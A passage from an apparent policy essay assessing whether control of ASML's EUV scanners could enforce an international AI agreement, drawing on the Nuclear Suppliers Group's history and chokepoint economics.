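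The suppliers pass all three tests against a country with no EUV scanners. ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to China, so it would lose no existing sales by continuing to refuse. China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, but it cannot buy an EUV scanner from anyone else.

The third test is much harder to pass against countries that already own scanners. Servicing and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026. Chipmakers rely on this work, but ASML also relies on the income, and everyone who buys chips would suffer if TSMC's machines began to fail.

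Stopping new orders would be less destructive. About 360 EUV scanners should be in operation at the end of 2026, and ASML's plans would bring the total to about 555 two years later. If the group stopped all deliveries for those two years, the world would have about a third fewer scanners than planned, though the existing ones would keep printing AI chips.

The hardest case would be an agreement that the United States joined and then broke. The Dutch and German governments could stop sending scanners, mirrors and European engineers. If Washington responded by withholding light sources and the stage that moves the mask, which Patel says ASML makes in Connecticut, neither side could build a complete scanner.

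American AI developers would hardly notice at first, because TSMC makes most of their processors on scanners it already owns in Taiwan. To affect them quickly, the Europeans would have to either stop servicing TSMC's machines, which would punish Taiwan for something it had not done, or ask TSMC to turn away American customers. Taiwan would probably refuse that request because it relies on the United States for weapons.

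The EUV lever works best against China and worst against the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are. An agreement meant to restrain both would need another way to make the United States comply. China could threaten to resume its own AI development if the United States broke the agreement, but that threat would not depend on control of EUV.

### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group worked

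India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it a peaceful explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common export conditions. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, as well as France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A suppliers' group can therefore include rivals and countries outside the wider treaty.

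The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, published in 1978, listed nuclear goods that members should sell only if the buyer promised not to use them for nuclear explosives, protected them from theft, accepted international inspections of them and got permission before passing some of them on. In 1992 the members agreed on a much stronger condition for most buyers: inspectors had to have access to all of a country's nuclear material, including what it had not imported. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, they also began to control goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

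An AI agreement would need something like the 1992 condition, because if inspectors could check only the imported EUV scanners, a country could use those for phone chips and make AI chips on its older DUV machines.

Denying India nuclear supplies had mixed results. After the test, Canada stopped helping with a power reactor in Rajasthan. India finished it without Canada and then built more reactors based on the Canadian design. It tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. But India had little uranium of its own and still needed foreign fuel, and by 2008 a fuel shortage had cut its reactors' output sharply. For EUV, this suggests that suppliers could keep influence for longer through parts and materials a country must keep buying than through the scanner's design, if those parts and materials are hard enough to make at home.

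In 2008 the United States asked the group to exempt India from the 1992 condition. Washington wanted closer ties with India, partly to balance China, and American companies hoped to sell reactors there. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted, then gave way in September. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons, but it kept its weapons and did not open its military sites.

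After India's exemption, China went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty. China argued that an older agreement covered the reactors. It has also blocked India's attempts to join the group, which decides by consensus. Many developing countries already resented the group as a club of suppliers that restricted technology the treaty had promised them for peaceful use. The exemption strengthened their argument, since India got nuclear trade without accepting the limits they had accepted.

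Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the nuclear treaty and its inspectors among their models for controlling computing power. An EUV group would have some advantages over the nuclear one because ASML has no competitors, whereas nuclear goods usually have several manufacturers. But the nuclear suppliers could rely on an inspection agency that had existed since 1957 and a widely accepted line between permitted and forbidden uses, which AI does not yet have. If an EUV group inspected other countries' fabs while American companies trained models without restriction, the excluded states would have stronger grounds for the same complaint as before.

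### Does using a chokepoint shorten its life?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways for a government to exploit a central position in an economic network. It can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or collect information about what they do (the "panopticon effect"). ASML's position allows both, since the company can refuse service and knows where its machines are. But a full cut-off would end most of the monitoring.

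Using a chokepoint also gives others a reason to avoid it. Fishman's example is the American financial sanctions on Russia in 2014. China was not the target, but it launched its own payment system the next year. About 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part. The system is much smaller than its Western counterpart, but it gives China a fallback if Washington cuts it off.

Even a small alternative can weaken a chokepoint a great deal. Clayton and colleagues show that a dominant supplier's power rises disproportionately as its share of an input approaches 100%. In the standard version of the kind of model they use, losing access multiplies the cost of the input by

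(1 ÷ (1 − share))^(1 ÷ (e − 1))

The share is the part of the buyer's spending that goes to the supplier, and *e* measures how easily the buyer can switch to others. The table uses *e* = 3 for illustration.

| Supplier's share | Cost after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times as high |
| 85% | 2.6 times as high |
| 95% | 4.5 times as high |
| 99% | 10 times as high |

At 100% the formula has no finite answer, because the buyer has no other supplier, which is China's position in EUV today. If Chinese machines could meet even 5% of the country's needs, the threat would be much weaker, and at 15% weaker still. The formula leaves out the delays in switching. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that power over a chokepoint also depends on stockpiles and on how long buyers need to test replacements and build new capacity.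 For EUV those delays are long, so the suppliers' power would probably fade over several years after the first Chinese machines entered production.

Clayton and colleagues also find that a dominant country can gain by limiting its own use of threats. If other countries trust the limit, they have less reason to pay for alternatives, so they stay dependent. A suppliers' group could limit itself in this way by publishing its conditions, selling to everyone who met them and adding no further demands.

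A reliable offer of supply would probably do more to reassure Europe, India or South Korea than China. In the model, governments weigh the benefits of trade against the risk of coercion. But China made EUV a national goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch blocked the export of its first machine, and a government that considers advanced chips essential to its survival may pay for its own scanner whatever the suppliers promise. The offer might still slow China's work on a scanner, because Chinese fabs would have less reason to put up with poor domestic machines.

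The group's purpose would also affect how it should treat China now. Fishman argues that a government that wants to deter a rival should build up the rival's dependence and hold the threat in reserve, while one that wants to weaken the rival should cut it off early. He warns against tightening controls step by step, because the target adapts after each step. Western governments have tightened lithography controls in roughly this way since 2019, and Chinese chipmakers have used the time to stockpile DUV machines. Supporters of the MATCH Act want to weaken China's chip industry, so an early cut-off suits them, but a group that wanted to trade access for inspections would need China to keep buying.

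A consensus rule could restrain overuse, since the Netherlands or Germany could veto a new restriction. But it would restrain the United States only if the United States also gave up the right to act alone. A US president could end the Dutch exemption from American rules on foreign-made chip equipment in a day, and the MATCH Act would override the exemption if the Dutch refused to match American controls. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Senate's draft of the defence bill contains the MATCH Act.
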